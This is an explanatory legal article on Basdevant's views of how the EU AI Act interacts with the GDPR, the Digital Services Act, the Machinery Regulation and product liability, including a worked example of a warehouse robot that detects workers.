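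The complaint relies on Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act. This provision prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. The research group AI Forensics searched the public repository of advertisements that X must keep and found several apparent cases, which the organisations describe in CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025):

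- The fashion company Shein targeted users who had engaged with keywords about French politics.
- TotalEnergies excluded users who had engaged with keywords about environmentalist politicians.
- McDonald's excluded users who had engaged with keywords about its own trade union, antidepressants or suicide.
- Brussels Signal, the outlet that reported Macron's Toulouse speech, targeted users who had engaged with keywords about far-right parties and politicians.

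The advertisers in these examples selected keywords, not categories such as "left-wing" or "depressed". The complaint therefore depends partly on whether engagement with a keyword reveals a sensitive fact about a person. Someone may read about antidepressants because they or a relative are ill, or because of a news story. But excluding everyone who engaged with the word can still disadvantage people with depression, even if many of those excluded do not have it. The organisations write of "potential" violations and of data that "appear to be" sensitive.

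The joint statement names Entropy but no individual lawyers, so it is better evidence of the firm's work than of Basdevant's personal views. The authorities do not appear to have announced a decision. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, but that plan concerned transparency and researchers' access to data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

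## How does he think the Act fits with the GDPR and other laws?

Basdevant thinks companies can't deal with the AI Act in isolation. In February 2024 he wrote that the Act would have to coexist with the GDPR, cybersecurity law, the rules for digital services and laws for particular sectors. He called for a full assessment of how these laws interact, so that the EU could find and resolve overlaps and conflicts. He singled out the GDPR as needing clarification but didn't name a specific conflict between it and the Act.

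He also urged business leaders to take part in consultations, such as those the CNIL was holding on the use of data to train models. He recommended international forums too, including the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Those forums may bring EU rules closer to other countries' rules, but only EU legislators, regulators and courts can settle how two EU laws fit together.

The EU has since done some of the mapping he asked for. Under its July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, so that some AI Act duties can be lifted. It must also publish guidelines on handling both sets of requirements together.

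### His advice to companies

In 2024, Basdevant recommended five steps, in this order: classify each AI system, document it, set up a governance committee, train staff, and plan around use cases instead of banning AI tools. The committee would assess ethical risks as well as legal compliance. Developers would get technical training, and all employees would learn about the ethics of AI.

Starting with classification makes sense because it determines how much of the rest the law requires. The Act does not require the committee, which is his own recommendation.

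His advice has two gaps. He doesn't tell companies to work out whether they are the provider or the deployer of each system, although most of the documentation duties fall on providers. He also doesn't include a GDPR step, such as checking the legal basis for using personal data, even though he had just warned about the overlap.

### Where the AI Act meets the GDPR

The GDPR still applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, and complying with the AI Act doesn't generally give a company permission to use that data. The Act makes limited exceptions for work in regulatory sandboxes and for correcting bias.

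The bias exception resolves a conflict between checking AI systems for bias and complying with the GDPR. A software company that wants to check whether its recruitment tool unfairly rejects applicants of a certain ethnic origin may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally prohibits companies from processing. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The 2026 amendments extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, keep the ethnicity data from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

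For ordinary personal data, the main question is whether a developer can train a model without asking people for consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses this. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities. It accepts that developers may rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't need consent, if they pass three tests:

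- **Purpose:** The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
- **Necessity:** The developer must have no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose, and the amount of personal data must be proportionate.
- **Balance:** People's rights and interests must not outweigh the developer's interest. Relevant factors include where the data came from and whether people could reasonably expect this use of it.

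The CNIL took a similar position in its June 2025 recommendations. It accepts legitimate interest as a basis for training, including on data scraped from the web, provided the developer adds safeguards. A month later it published guidance on when the GDPR applies to a trained model.

A trained model doesn't usually store records the way a database does, but the EDPB considers that the model's parameters may still have "absorbed" personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can't be anonymous.

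Whether a model still contains personal data also matters to companies that use other developers' models. If it does, a company deploying it should check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training shouldn't make its later use unlawful under the GDPR. Developers therefore have a strong reason to prove anonymity, but people whose data a developer misused may be unable to stop the model's use.

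The opinion does not analyse several other issues, including sensitive data, automated decisions and the reuse of data for a new purpose. Sensitive data is a serious problem for web scraping. The EDPB cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that one sensitive item can make it unlawful to process a whole set of mixed data, if the company collected the data in bulk and couldn't separate it at the time, unless an exception applies. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcome the confirmation that legitimate interest can be a legal basis, but say companies are only "partway" to practical solutions.

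The two laws also overlap on impact assessments. The GDPR requires one when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Since July 2026 the Act has let these deployers copy or refer to relevant parts of the GDPR assessment, though a bank will still need to complete both.

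### The pending reform of the GDPR

The EU may soon write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR itself. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, the data-law proposal separate from the AI amendments. In April 2026 the member states opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October they had changed their minds.

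Their negotiating position of 21 October would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when developing or operating AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade article. The balancing test would remain, and people could object regardless of the legal basis. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

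The member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But they would add a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, isn't personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes.

The law firm Noerr had criticised the earlier deletion of the AI article, and argues in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that an explicit rule would reduce legal uncertainty. The privacy group noyb takes the opposite view and calls the October position "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Since regulators already accept legitimate interest, the rule for ordinary data would mostly add certainty. The rule for sensitive data would change more, because it addresses a problem the EDPB's opinion left open.

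None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. The two institutions must then negotiate, so some of the ambiguity Basdevant pointed to in 2024 remains.

### His 2026 article on physical AI

Basdevant returned to overlapping laws in *The rise of Physical AI* (March 2026), which discusses AI that perceives its surroundings and acts in them, mainly through robots. Such systems may use a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. A robot could use one to anticipate that an object will slip or that a person will step into its path.

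These systems need video, depth measurements and 3D scans, which raise different legal questions from text. Basdevant gives the example of a company that scans the insides of buildings to train robots. Even if the scans show no identifiable people, furniture and personal objects may reveal sensitive information. The scans may also include artworks, so he asks whether scanning a room legally amounts to reproducing them.

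He also warns regulators not to treat all synthetic data alike. A physics simulation may belong entirely to its developer, while a 3D reconstruction of a real place may contain protected works or personal data. The CNIL's research lab raised related concerns a day later. In *Are there humans in world models?*, Chatellier (2026) notes that the data's sources are sometimes unclear and that collecting it creates new challenges for people's rights.

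Basdevant lists seven layers of law that can cover a robot: data protection, the AI Act, product safety and liability, machinery, cybersecurity, intellectual property and contracts. "They apply simultaneously, and often inconsistently, to the same system", he writes.

He gives better evidence that the laws apply "simultaneously" than that they apply "inconsistently". His clearest example of inconsistency is a difference in definitions. A robot may contain an "AI system" under the AI Act without meeting the Machinery Regulation's criteria for AI-based machinery, which put more weight on self-evolving behaviour. This makes it unclear which duties apply, but he gives no case where obeying one law would mean breaking another.

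### A warehouse robot under three laws

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot that moves shelves in a warehouse. Its cameras and an AI model detect workers and stop the robot before it hits them. The robot also sends footage to the manufacturer, which uses it to retrain the model and then installs the new version.

**The AI Act.** The detection model is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. It is high-risk only if the robot also needs a third-party safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires such an assessment for safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that includes a model that changes only when the manufacturer installs an update. Whether the robot is high-risk could therefore depend on the difference in definitions that Basdevant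 noticed.

He also writes that many such systems are likely to be high-risk, "particularly when used in workplaces". If the warehouse operator used the AI to rate workers' performance, that would fall within the Act's high-risk category for employment, though workplace use alone would not.

**The Machinery Regulation.** When Basdevant wrote, high-risk robots were due to face the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and machinery law. Under the July 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act does not apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery, so machinery law alone sets those requirements. EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, says in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers won't, in principle, need a separate AI Act assessment.

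This removes much of the overlap between software and machinery rules that he described. But the exemption doesn't cover AI that is high-risk for another reason, so a function that rates workers would still have to meet the Act's full requirements from December 2027.

Footage of identifiable workers is personal data under the GDPR. The warehouse operator will usually be responsible for filming them during daily work, and the manufacturer for using the footage to improve its product. Preventing collisions is a strong legitimate interest, and workers would expect the robot to see them, but they may not expect the manufacturer to train its next model on their images. The manufacturer therefore needs its own justification for retraining, and should consider blurring faces or using depth data instead of video. Basdevant identifies the same difficulties with the legal basis for continuous filming,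 proportionality and the later use of data for training.

### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Basdevant asks when retraining changes a robot so much that it needs a new safety assessment. He suggests that manufacturers define the acceptable range of change from the outset, including model updates, retraining and parameter adjustments, and document it along with the robot's intended use.

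The AI Act already had a similar rule, which his article doesn't mention. Under the Act's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture or a new purpose as examples. Changes don't count if the provider planned them in advance and included them in the original assessment, whether or not the system keeps learning after sale.

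This rule stopped covering the robot's safety function in July 2026, and the Commission isn't required to carry the rule over into machinery law. Under the Machinery Regulation's own test, a change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain physical or control-system protections necessary. The table compares the two tests.

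| Update to the robot | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining; the robot detects people as well as before | Not substantial | Not substantial if the original assessment covered it |
| Unplanned retraining; the robot misses more people | Substantial only if it makes the specified protections necessary | Substantial if the system may no longer comply |
| New function that rates workers' speed | Probably not substantial, since safety is unaffected | New purpose, which brings the full high-risk duties |

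His proposal is therefore still useful under machinery law, because both tests take planning into account. The second row also supports his wider complaint that lawmakers designed these rules for stable products. Retraining can make a robot more dangerous without creating an obvious need for a new guard, and restoring the previous model may be the better remedy.

However, a manufacturer can't make an unsafe update acceptable by describing a very wide range of change in advance. It would need to set measurable limits, such as a minimum detection rate in poor light, and test each new version against them.

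### Access to documents and liability

Operators may need technical documents, logs or evaluation tools that only the manufacturer or model developer has. Basdevant recommends that contracts specify who can access these, divide responsibilities and set out how the companies will cooperate if a change could trigger new legal duties. For the warehouse robot, a contract could require notice before each update, the latest test results and access to the logs after an accident.

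The AI Act requires something similar higher up the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the companies that supply its models or components on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches punishable by fines. But the duty doesn't give an ordinary operator the same access, and it no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery. Contracts therefore matter more for robots now than when Basdevant wrote.

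He says liability is complex because the manufacturer, simulation provider, integrator and operator can all influence a robot's behaviour. He names the Product Liability Directive but doesn't explain how it would apply. The directive's new version covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective update injures a worker, the manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't at fault, because it controlled the update. An operator that substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. A supplier of a defective component, such as the detection model, may also be liable.

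According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until the EU has harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A contract can decide which company ultimately pays, but it can't remove the manufacturer's liability to the injured worker under the directive.
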